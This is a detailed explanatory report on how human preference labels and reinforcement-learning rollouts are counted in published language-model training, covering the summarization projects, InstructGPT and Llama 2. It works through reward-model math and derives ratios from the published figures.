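# Human preference labels and reinforcement-learning samples in published language-model training, from InstructGPT to 2026

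## What counts as a human preference label and as a reinforcement-learning sample

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF belongs to the second group, and OpenAI's use of it for ChatGPT made it widely known.

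The numbers of human preference labels and rollouts give a rough idea of what went into such a training run. A human preference label is a judgment made by a person, and a rollout is a response that the model produces and the training system scores during reinforcement learning. Labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a web chapter of the same book, puts the cost of doing it well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Rollouts take computing time, so a developer can increase their number without collecting more labels. The number of rollouts per human label measures how far this has gone, but it is hard to work out because developers publish both counts in several different units, sometimes under the same name.

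### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and this sequence of steps became standard. First, hired labelers write good answers to prompts (the texts that a user might type), and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate these demonstrations. A demonstration often takes more human work than a judgment, but it is not a preference label, because the labeler does not compare answers.

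Next, in preference collection, the model produces several responses to one prompt and a labeler ranks them by quality. One recorded ranking is one human preference label, whether it covers two responses or nine. Lambert points out that the judgment is relative, so the labeler picks the least bad response even when every response is wrong. He also says the reason for asking people to compare responses is that telling a good answer from a poor one is much easier than writing a good one.

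The developer then trains a reward model on these labels. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much labelers would like the response.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The system draws a prompt, the model produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for this stage, without any human labels. They called each pass an episode, which ends after one prompt, one response and one reward. Lambert uses "episode" and "rollout" for the same thing.

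### How a fixed set of labels can score new responses

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single score, r, in place of the next token. Fitting it requires some link between scores and human choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

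P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training searches for scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, for each pair,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. The correction grows with the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.12 when the chosen response leads by two points and 0.88 when it trails by two. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly.

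Computing the loss requires two responses and a human judgment between them, but the trained scoring function takes one response at a time and requires no judgment. The developer can therefore use it to score new responses to prompts that no labeler ever saw. This means the number of scored responses isn't limited by the number of labels, and a function trained on ten thousand labels can score ten thousand responses or ten million with no further human work. The scores have no natural zero, since adding five points to all of them leaves every difference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

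The reward model's scores can become less reliable as training proceeds. The reward model learns to approximate labelers' judgments of responses from particular versions of the language model. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its responses become less like those the labelers judged, and it can end up producing text that scores well but that people would dislike. Lambert treats this over-optimization as a persistent risk of the method. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model (the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance). They can also collect new labels on the current model's responses, which increases the label count.

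Some tasks don't need a reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can extract the final answer from a response and compare the two, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Lambert, whose team coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" while building the Tülu 3 models, notes that the rule need not contain a single right answer, since many programs can pass the same tests. A run that uses only verifiable rewards has rollouts but no preference labels, so a ratio of rollouts to labels can't be calculated. If the same model also went through preference training at another stage, the ratio can be calculated, but those labels weren't used to score the rollouts with verifiable rewards.

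### The units that developers publish

Developers sometimes give the size of a preference dataset in prompts, although a prompt itself contains no judgment. Ouyang and colleagues did so, and their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A comparison is a preference between exactly two responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so ranking four responses gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36. A paper can therefore count a labeler's ranking of nine responses as one prompt, one ranking or 36 comparisons.

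The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses depend on one another. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways without ties, whereas 36 independent choices between two options would have about 69 billion possible outcomes. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each of the K responses to a prompt appeared in as many as K−1 separate updates. They then processed all the comparisons from a prompt together and averaged the loss over them. The number of rankings is therefore a better measure of human work than the number of comparisons, which better reflects what enters the loss.

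"Annotated example" is the loosest of the terms. It can mean a demonstration, a comparison, a thumbs-up, or a rating of one response from 1 to 5. A rating on its own is not a preference label, but a developer can make pairs from ratings by matching the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. Lambert also describes graded comparisons, in which the labeler marks how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers have usually reduced these to a plain choice before training, so a graded comparison is still one label. Conversations are harder to count because a labeler may judge every turn, and the developer may then make many training prompts from one conversation.

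Some preference pairs are created without a person, so a dataset of a million pairs may contain no human preference labels. A developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or ask another language model to choose the better response, which produces an AI-judged preference.

On the reinforcement-learning side the basic formula is

rollouts = steps × prompts per step × responses per prompt

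A developer may state the count directly or publish the three factors that a reader can multiply to get it. If the developer doesn't state the count and any factor is missing, the count is undisclosed.

"Step" in this formula must mean one round of fresh sampling. In most machine-learning writing, a step is one update of the model's parameters, and reinforcement-learning algorithms often make several updates from the same batch of rollouts. Lambert says one to four updates per batch is common and cites DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, as using 16. Dividing the total number of parameter updates by the number of updates per batch gives the number of steps for this formula.

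Batch size is ambiguous in a similar way. A batch of 512 may mean 512 prompts, or 64 prompts with eight responses each. A reader who mistakes the second for the first and multiplies by eight will overstate the number of rollouts eightfold. The formula does not use the number of distinct prompts in the training set, because a run can sample new responses to the same prompt many times. Length does not affect the count either, so a one-line reply and a 100,000-token chain of reasoning are one rollout each.

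Even when all three factors are known, their product can undercount the responses the model generated. DAPO discards prompts whose responses all received the same reward, since they carry no learning signal. If the published batch size counts only what remained, the product leaves out the responses to the discarded prompts.

### How four training methods use samples

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The model responds to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the responses. A further network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward to expect. The difference between the reward obtained and the estimate is the advantage, A. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, tokens with a negative one less. To keep the change small, PPO tracks ρ, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at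 the time of sampling, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. This limit lets the developer reuse a batch for several updates without the model lurching away from the data. Since the value function supplies the expected reward, PPO can work with a single response per prompt.

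DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and samples a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses solve a problem, and correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Those eight still count as rollouts, though comparing them adds no training signal. Lambert observes that developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, which multiplies the rollout count.

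Rejection sampling also produces several responses per prompt and scores them with a reward model, but it then fine-tunes the language model on only the best one, much as if a labeler had written it. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 10,000 scored samples, of which 1,000 reach the training data. Lambert lists this as the most basic RLHF technique, though the update itself is ordinary imitation. Rejection samples need a separate count because the developer discards most of them, whereas PPO and GRPO rollouts directly drive a reinforcement-learning update.

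Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the pairwise loss above, with a different quantity in place of the score:

r(response) = β · log(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The derivation also adds a term to r that depends only on the prompt, but it is the same for both responses and cancels in the subtraction. DPO needs only the probabilities of two responses already in the dataset. The model generates no new responses during training, so there is no rollout count to disclose, and multiplying DPO's steps by its batch size gives only the number of times training went over stored pairs. A model did sample those responses earlier, though perhaps not the one being trained. Online variants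 of DPO, however, sample new responses from the current model during training, and a developer could report how many.

### An invented example

Suppose labelers rank four responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The developer trains a reward model on the rankings and then runs 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Result |
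|---|---|---|
| Rankings (human preference labels) | 1,000 prompts × 1 | 1,000 |
| Comparisons | 1,000 × (4 × 3 ÷ 2) | 6,000 |
| Rollouts per step | 64 × 8 | 512 |
| Rollouts | 100 × 512 | 51,200 |
| Rollouts per ranking | 51,200 ÷ 1,000 | 51.2 |
| Rollouts per comparison | 51,200 ÷ 6,000 | about 8.5 |

The last two rows describe the same run. Another 100 steps would double both figures without a single new judgment from a labeler.

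Suppose the developer's paper gives only "100 steps, batch size 64, 8 responses per prompt". If the steps were parameter updates, with four updates per batch, the model sampled only 25 batches, and the total falls to 12,800 rollouts, or 12.8 per ranking. If the batch size counted responses instead of prompts, the total is 6,400. If both are true, the total is 1,600, or 1.6 rollouts per ranking and about 0.27 per comparison.

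## 2019 to 2022: summarization models and InstructGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports both the number of human labels and the number of reinforcement-learning episodes. The OpenAI researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four narrow writing tasks. For each label, a person read four responses to the same prompt and picked the best. Two tasks asked for a cheerful or a vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book, and 5,000 labels were enough for each. The other two asked for summaries of Reddit posts or news articles and used up to 60,000 labels each. The main runs had 2 million episodes, which works out to 400 episodes per label for the continuation tasks and about 33 for the summary tasks at 60,000 labels.

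Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They report 64,832 comparisons and 1 million episodes, or 15.4 episodes per comparison. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the method to open-ended conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They showed labelers two responses at each turn. Labelers picked the more helpful one or, when their job was to provoke harmful answers, the more harmful one. Each choice is one comparison, so a single conversation can yield several.

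### How far one set of labels could go

The gap between the number of labels and the number of episodes caused trouble from the start. Ziegler and colleagues tried to use one network as both the reward model and the language model being trained. This failed, and they blamed a "massive imbalance of data", since the reward model had at most 60,000 labels while the language model had 2 million episodes. To keep the network good at both jobs, they had to go over the labels many times, which made it overfit. They went back to two separate networks.

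Extra labels did not always help much. On the cheerful-continuation task, judges preferred the model trained with 20,000 labels to the one trained with 5,000 only 52% of the time. Both runs used 2 million episodes, which is 100 per label for the larger set and 400 for the smaller. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

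Extra training against the same labels also had limits. Stiennon and colleagues varied how hard they optimized against one of their earlier reward models. People preferred the summaries produced with light optimization, but with heavy optimization the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one for reinforcement learning and the other to check the same language model. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher average scores. To address this, Anthropic had its labelers compare responses from updated models and retrained on their choices roughly every week.

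The 2019 label counts are higher than the number of distinct queries because Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each and counted every answer. If that 5% refers to distinct queries, 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 of them (60,000 ÷ 1.2). The counts also include labels collected to check progress during training. They exclude the questions used to test labelers and the discarded work of bad labelers, so Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the total human effort was somewhat higher than the label count.

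### The missing comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarization data, 2.7 times the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues reported for the same project.

Part of the difference arises because the 64,832 comparisons that "Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports releasing don't include its evaluation data, which contains more comparisons. A published breakdown of the labels behind the final reward model adds up to 64,709, so the paper's figure describes the training labels to within about a hundred.

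Evaluation data can't be the whole explanation, though. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the project from OpenAI's released files and report 92,858 comparisons in the training portion alone, 28,026 more than the original paper gives. Repeated judgments might account for some of these, because Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. But even if every answer from that pool were a repeat, that would explain at most about 18,600 rows (20% of 92,858). The extra rows don't seem to come from a new kind of comparison either, since Huang and colleagues count 47 pairings of summary sources in the training portion and the original breakdown has 46. Stiennon and colleagues mention cleaning their dataset between reward models, so one guess is that they dropped rows that stayed in the released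 files.

Meta most likely got its number by pooling the training and validation portions. If so, the validation portion must contain the other 83,767 comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe it as far more varied than the training portion, with 241 pairings of sources, but that doesn't establish its size, and the explanation remains unconfirmed.

A million episodes works out to 15.4 per comparison using the original count, 10.8 using the released training data and 5.7 using Meta's total. The original count is best here because it matches the labels that trained the final reward model. Validation comparisons are also human preference labels, but they did not train the model that scored the rollouts.

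### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI moved from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. The contractors had to pass a screening test, part of which measured how well their rankings agreed with the researchers'. For each set of responses, a contractor rated every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the whole set. Each ranking therefore took more work than just putting the responses in order, though the separate ratings are not preference labels.

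Ouyang and colleagues measure each dataset in prompts. The reward-model data has 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 submitted by customers and 6,623 written by labelers, plus 17,887 validation prompts. The demonstration data has 12,725 training prompts. The PPO stage used 31,144 training prompts, all from customers and none with a human label.

Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each reward-model prompt. Assuming one ranking per prompt, they produced 33,207 human preference labels for the 33,207 training prompts. The number is higher if two labelers ranked some of the same prompts. Labelers read between 132,828 and 298,863 responses for the training data alone.

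Ouyang and colleagues do not state the number of comparisons, but the range of K (the number of responses ranked) sets limits on it:

- if K was always 4, 33,207 × 6 = 199,242 comparisons
- if K was always 9, 33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 comparisons

The InstructGPT paper describes the number of ranked pairs as "an order of magnitude larger" than the number of prompts. Taken literally, that means about 332,000 comparisons, the total if labelers ranked five responses to every prompt (K = 5). The phrase is too imprecise to establish the exact number, but it suggests that the true figure is nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

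OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and dropped tied pairs before training. The derived figures are therefore maximums for each value of K. If labelers mostly ranked four responses and often tied them, the reward model could have been trained on fewer than 199,242 pairs.

### Why one prompt became one training example

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons, because comparisons from the same ranking share responses. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over the shuffled data is much like eight passes over that response. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for several passes also overfitted the model quickly.

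Once Ouyang and colleagues kept each prompt's comparisons together, a batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons (64 × 36), and one pass over the data took about 519 updates (33,207 ÷ 64). A comparison from a ranking of four responses counts for a sixth of its prompt's loss, and one from a ranking of nine counts for a thirty-sixth, so a long ranking does not automatically outweigh a short one. Grouping the comparisons also saved computing time because the network processes each response only once. By their count, a ranking of K responses takes K forward passes instead of K(K−1)/2, or nine instead of 36 for a ranking of nine.

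Because of this overlap, InstructGPT had about five times as many comparisons as the summarization project (perhaps 332,000, against 64,832) from roughly half as many recorded judgments.

### InstructGPT's rollouts

Ouyang and colleagues state that they trained all their reinforcement-learning models for 256,000 episodes with a batch size of 512, which makes 500 batches. They split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 and went through it once, for 4,000 parameter updates in total. Because each update used 64 episodes, multiplying the number of updates by 512 would give about 2 million rollouts, eight times too many. On average, the model answered each of the 31,144 prompts about eight times during a run.

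The table divides the 256,000 rollouts by each possible count of human judgments. OpenAI states the numbers of prompts, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Unit of human judgment | Count | Rollouts per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training rankings | 33,207 | 7.7 |
| Training and validation rankings | 51,094 | 5.0 |
| Training comparisons, K always 4 | 199,242 | 1.3 |
| Training comparisons, K always 5 | 332,070 | 0.8 |
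| Training comparisons, K always 9 | 1,195,452 | 0.2 |

Whether InstructGPT used more rollouts than human labels depends on what counts as a label. If each ranking counts as one label, its 256,000 rollouts outnumber the labels almost eight to one. If each comparison counts as one, there were more labels than rollouts as long as the rankings produced more than 256,000 comparisons, an average of just under eight per prompt.

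These ratios are for one run. OpenAI trained models of three sizes, each with and without ordinary text from the original training data mixed into the PPO updates, and used a single reward model to score all their responses. The six runs of 256,000 episodes each produced 1,536,000 rollouts, or about 46 per ranking, excluding any experiments along the way. This total also excludes the mixed-in text, because the model did not generate it and the reward model did not score it. There were eight pieces of that text per episode, or about 2 million in each run that used it.

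Compared with its predecessors, InstructGPT had a low ratio:

| Project | Human preference labels | Rollouts (stated) | Rollouts per label (derived) | Response length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 choices among four (stated) | 2,000,000 | 400 | 24 tokens |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 choices among four (stated) | 2,000,000 | 33 | 75 tokens |
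| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons (stated) | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 48 tokens |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings of four to nine (derived from prompts) | 256,000 | 7.7 | 1,000 tokens |

Rollouts per label fell from 2019 to 2022, but responses became much longer, so the fall doesn't show that OpenAI was doing less reinforcement learning. Two million summaries of at most 75 tokens contain no more than 150 million tokens, while 256,000 InstructGPT responses could contain up to 256 million. The early part of the decline also depends on how labels are counted. Picking the best of four responses implies three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others. Counted that way, the 2019 summaries had about 11 rollouts per comparison, and the ratio rose to 15.4 in 2020 before dropping with InstructGPT.

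### What the labelers judged, and how well they agreed

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from models that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. Some involved responses from PPO-trained models, but Ouyang and colleagues do not give the share. In the earlier summarization project, 14,680 of the 64,709 comparisons (23%) included at least one summary from a PPO-trained model, according to the breakdown Stiennon and colleagues published for their final reward model. None of those summaries came from the project's final PPO-trained models, which did not exist yet.

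As PPO changed the language model, its responses became less like the ones labelers had judged. More labels on the early responses would have done little to fix this, so it matters which responses are labeled as well as how many. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to address the problem by collecting labels throughout training and retraining the reward model 19 times. This seemed to help with summaries, but it made quality control so hard that they did not notice that their labelers were favoring copied sentences. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

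InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the group left out. The reward models predicted the preferences of left-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other people, at least those who had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

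A reward model could probably match a single labeler's choices more often than the 72.6% rate at which two labelers agree. Suppose each labeler independently sides with the majority view with probability p. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would match a single labeler about 84% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real comparisons vary in difficulty, but it suggests that part of the disagreement is noise that extra labels on the same pair would average out. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one label for most comparisons because they wanted as many labels as possible.

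## 2023: Llama 2 and its 1.4 million human comparisons

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download under a license. Meta trained the conversational versions, Llama 2-Chat, with 1,418,091 human comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had reported for its summarization project. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) breaks this number down by week but gives much less detail about reinforcement learning. Based on the disclosed PPO details, there were about 7 to 14 times as many human comparisons as rollouts. But Meta also used rejection sampling, and it did not disclose how many responses it sampled that way. That number is probably far larger.

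### How Meta collected a comparison

An annotator wrote a prompt and read two responses to it. The responses came from two variants of the model, and Meta varied the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) to make them differ more. The annotator had to pick one, then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

Each choice is one comparison and one human preference label, so the Llama 2 count doesn't have InstructGPT's ambiguity between rankings and comparisons. Touvron and colleagues say they showed only two responses at a time to collect the widest range of prompts. The number of distinct prompts is undisclosed. Dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, and it isn't clear whether one dialogue could supply several comparisons, so some comparisons may overlap.

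For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, chose the safer of two responses, and recorded whether each was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta excluded any pair where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. It did not disclose how many pairs it excluded, so annotators may have made more judgments than the total includes.

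Each of Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons probably records one annotator's judgment. Touvron and colleagues describe a single annotator choosing in their account of preference collection, and they mention three annotators per item only when they describe evaluations. Lambert's *Llama 2*, a review published in the newsletter Interconnects when the models came out, instead says Meta used a consensus of three votes per pair, which would mean about 4.25 million individual judgments (1,418,091 × 3).

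Candidate annotators took four tests. One required them to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, and another required them to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions about response quality. As with InstructGPT, the developer therefore selected annotators partly for agreeing with it. Meta has not disclosed how many annotators it used.

Meta put most of its annotation effort for Llama 2 into comparisons. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after researchers examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people had written. The 1.4 million comparisons amount to about 51 per demonstration, whereas InstructGPT had 2.6 rankings per demonstration.

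### Fourteen weekly batches

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The running totals here are derived by addition, and the other figures are Meta's.

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159.3 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 170.7 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 195.5 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 182.9 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 163.1 |
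| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 198.1 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210.0 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 212.1 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 214.8 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230.2 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 251.1 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 250.9 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 255.6 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 258.9 |

By the fourth week, Meta had more comparisons than OpenAI's summarization project had used for its final reward model. The last batch was 45 times the size of the first, and the last four batches made up 55% of the total. Touvron and colleagues attributed the growth to hiring more annotators, who also became faster with practice.

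The comparisons also became longer. Responses grew by about 60% between the first batch and the last, and the average example, including the earlier turns of the conversation, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. The number of comparisons therefore understates how much more reading Meta was paying for by the end. Lambert guessed that the collection had cost millions of dollars.

Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of the 14 batches to test its reward models. That makes 14,000 examples, or up to 28,000 if it did this separately for helpfulness and safety. Even if the 1.4 million comparisons include these examples, they are at most 2% of the total.

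### Forum votes in the same table

Touvron and colleagues list Meta's comparisons in a table with seven public datasets that they also used to train the reward models. The table's rows add up to 2,920,903 comparisons, 1,577 more than the printed total of 2,919,326. The total row also lists an average of 1.6 turns per dialogue, but weighting each dataset by its number of comparisons gives about 2.5. The total row may have come from an earlier version of the data. Meta's own count of 1,418,091 looks sound, since its 14 batches add up to exactly that number.

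Less than half of the 2.9 million pairs are Meta's. The rest come from several kinds of source:

| Where the preference came from | Datasets | Pairs (derived by adding rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's annotators | Meta helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 |
| Labelers for Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless, OpenAI Summarize, OpenAI WebGPT | 356,311 |
| Votes on internet forums | StackExchange, Stanford SHP | 1,113,362 |
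| Automatic pairing | Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |

The forum pairs record what users upvoted. In the Stanford data, for example, each pair consists of two comments under the same Reddit post. The dataset's builders treat the later comment as preferred if it has the higher score, since it had less time to collect votes. People wrote the comments and nobody had to compare them directly, so these pairs are not human preference labels as this report uses the term. The table's total of 2.9 million comparisons includes them and is roughly double the number that Meta commissioned.

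Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. Meta did not disclose how the 1,418,091 comparisons divide between helpfulness and safety, or how many pairs went into each model.

### Why Meta kept collecting labels

Meta collected human comparisons of its latest models' responses before each new round of tuning, so that the reward models would stay accurate as the language model changed. It trained five successive versions this way, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta sampled responses from both the new version and the previous one, so it could also use the labels to see which version annotators preferred.

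Touvron and colleagues cite earlier research for the loss of accuracy and don't report a rate for their own models. Lambert says in his textbook that the need for labels on the current model's responses is "not well documented", although several developers train in stages, which is consistent with it. Meta's tests of other developers' reward models offer some indirect support. On Meta's helpfulness test, the Open Assistant project's reward model picked the preferred response 53.8% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, while Meta's own helpfulness model picked it 63.2% of the time. But the Open Assistant model used a different underlying network and was trained on labels from people following different guidelines, so old or unfamiliar responses may not explain the whole gap.

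Working in rounds also made practical sense. In a 2024 Interconnects article, Lambert points out that annotation companies deliver data in installments, and that a series of small training runs lets a developer check progress before all the data arrives.

### Weaker preferences in later batches

Both reward models performed well when annotators had a strong preference and poorly when annotators had almost none. All the figures in this table are Meta's.

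| Annotator's grade | Safety model, safety test | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so both reward models were close to guessing on near-ties. The labels may be as much the cause as the models. Annotators also agreed with one another less when the two responses were similar, and a reward model can't predict a choice that depends mostly on which annotator made it.

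Near-ties became much more common in later batches. Touvron and colleagues show this in a graph without giving percentages, and explain that better models often produced two equally good responses. The largest batches therefore had the highest share of weak preferences.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how common weak preferences were. Suppose every strong preference in the safety test was of the "better" grade (76.3% accuracy) and every weak one was a near-tie (55.3%). To reach the overall 64.5%, strong preferences would have to make up about 44% of the test:

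0.44 × 76.3 + 0.56 × 55.3 ≈ 64.5

Any other mix of grades would mean a smaller share of strong preferences, so in at least 56% of the safety test pairs, the preferred response was only slightly or negligibly better. That share is probably higher in the full collection, because Meta took 1,000 test examples from each batch regardless of its size, which overweights the small early batches.

OpenAI had dropped tied pairs before training InstructGPT's reward model. Meta made annotators choose and kept the near-ties, but it used the grades to give them less influence. It subtracted a margin m inside the usual loss:

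loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version of Llama 2's reward-model loss, the margin was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

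Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on a growing number of weekly batches and found that accuracy had not leveled off by the time Meta stopped collecting labels. They took this as a sign that further annotation would bring more improvement. But each added batch contained responses from newer models, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of fresher ones. If the test set pooled examples from all 14 weeks, as Meta's main test sets did, a reward model trained only on the early batches would have been at a disadvantage on the later examples because it had both fewer labels and older ones.

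### PPO rollouts

Touvron and colleagues state that they ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations on each model, with a batch size of 512. They also state that PPO used one response per prompt. The number of rollouts per model is therefore derived as follows:

- 200 × 512 = 102,400
- 400 × 512 = 204,800

Meta split each batch into minibatches of 64 and made one update per minibatch, so a run had 1,600 to 3,200 parameter updates. InstructGPT used the same batch and minibatch sizes for 500 batches, so Meta's PPO runs were 40% to 80% as long.

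Dividing 1,418,091 comparisons by these totals gives 6.9 to 13.8 comparisons per PPO rollout, or 0.07 to 0.14 rollouts per comparison, whereas InstructGPT had 7.7 rollouts per ranking. Counting a PPO run for each of the four model sizes (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) raises the total to between 409,600 and 819,200 rollouts, still fewer than the number of comparisons. Meta may have run PPO more than once per model, but even at 400 iterations per run, one model would have needed seven runs to produce more rollouts than there were comparisons.

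Meta produced its rollouts in far less time than the 14 weeks it spent collecting human comparisons. An iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds on average, so a full reinforcement-learning run lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

The short runs may also have limited over-optimization. The scores from Anthropic's two reward models had begun to diverge at about 150,000 samples, which is within Meta's range, although the models and data were different. Meta checked for the same problem with a second reward model trained on public data and did not see the scores diverge. Touvron and colleagues suggest that updating the models in rounds may have helped.

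### The missing rejection samples

The PPO count leaves out most of Llama 2-Chat's development. Until RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, and after that it added PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. For rejection sampling, Meta sampled responses only from the 70-billion-parameter model and scored them with its best reward model at the time. It trained the smaller models on the large model's selected responses.

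Touvron and colleagues classify both methods as reinforcement learning, but for rejection sampling they give neither the number of responses per prompt (K) nor the number of prompts, so the total number of responses is undisclosed. They graph how the best reward rises as the number of samples per prompt goes from 1 to 100, but the graphs don't show which value they used in training. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the documentation of six model families, including Llama, and found similar gaps. Developers mostly described how they collected preferences, but not how they selected prompts or filtered data.

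The best clue to the scale comes from *Code Llama*, another Meta paper from 2023, in which Rozière, Gehring and colleagues reused the instruction data from Llama 2's RLHF-V5 stage to train a programming model. They describe the data as containing thousands of supervised examples and "millions of Rejection Sampling examples", each of which a reward model selected from several responses. If there were two million such examples, each chosen from three responses, the reward model would have scored 6 million responses, or 4.2 per human comparison.

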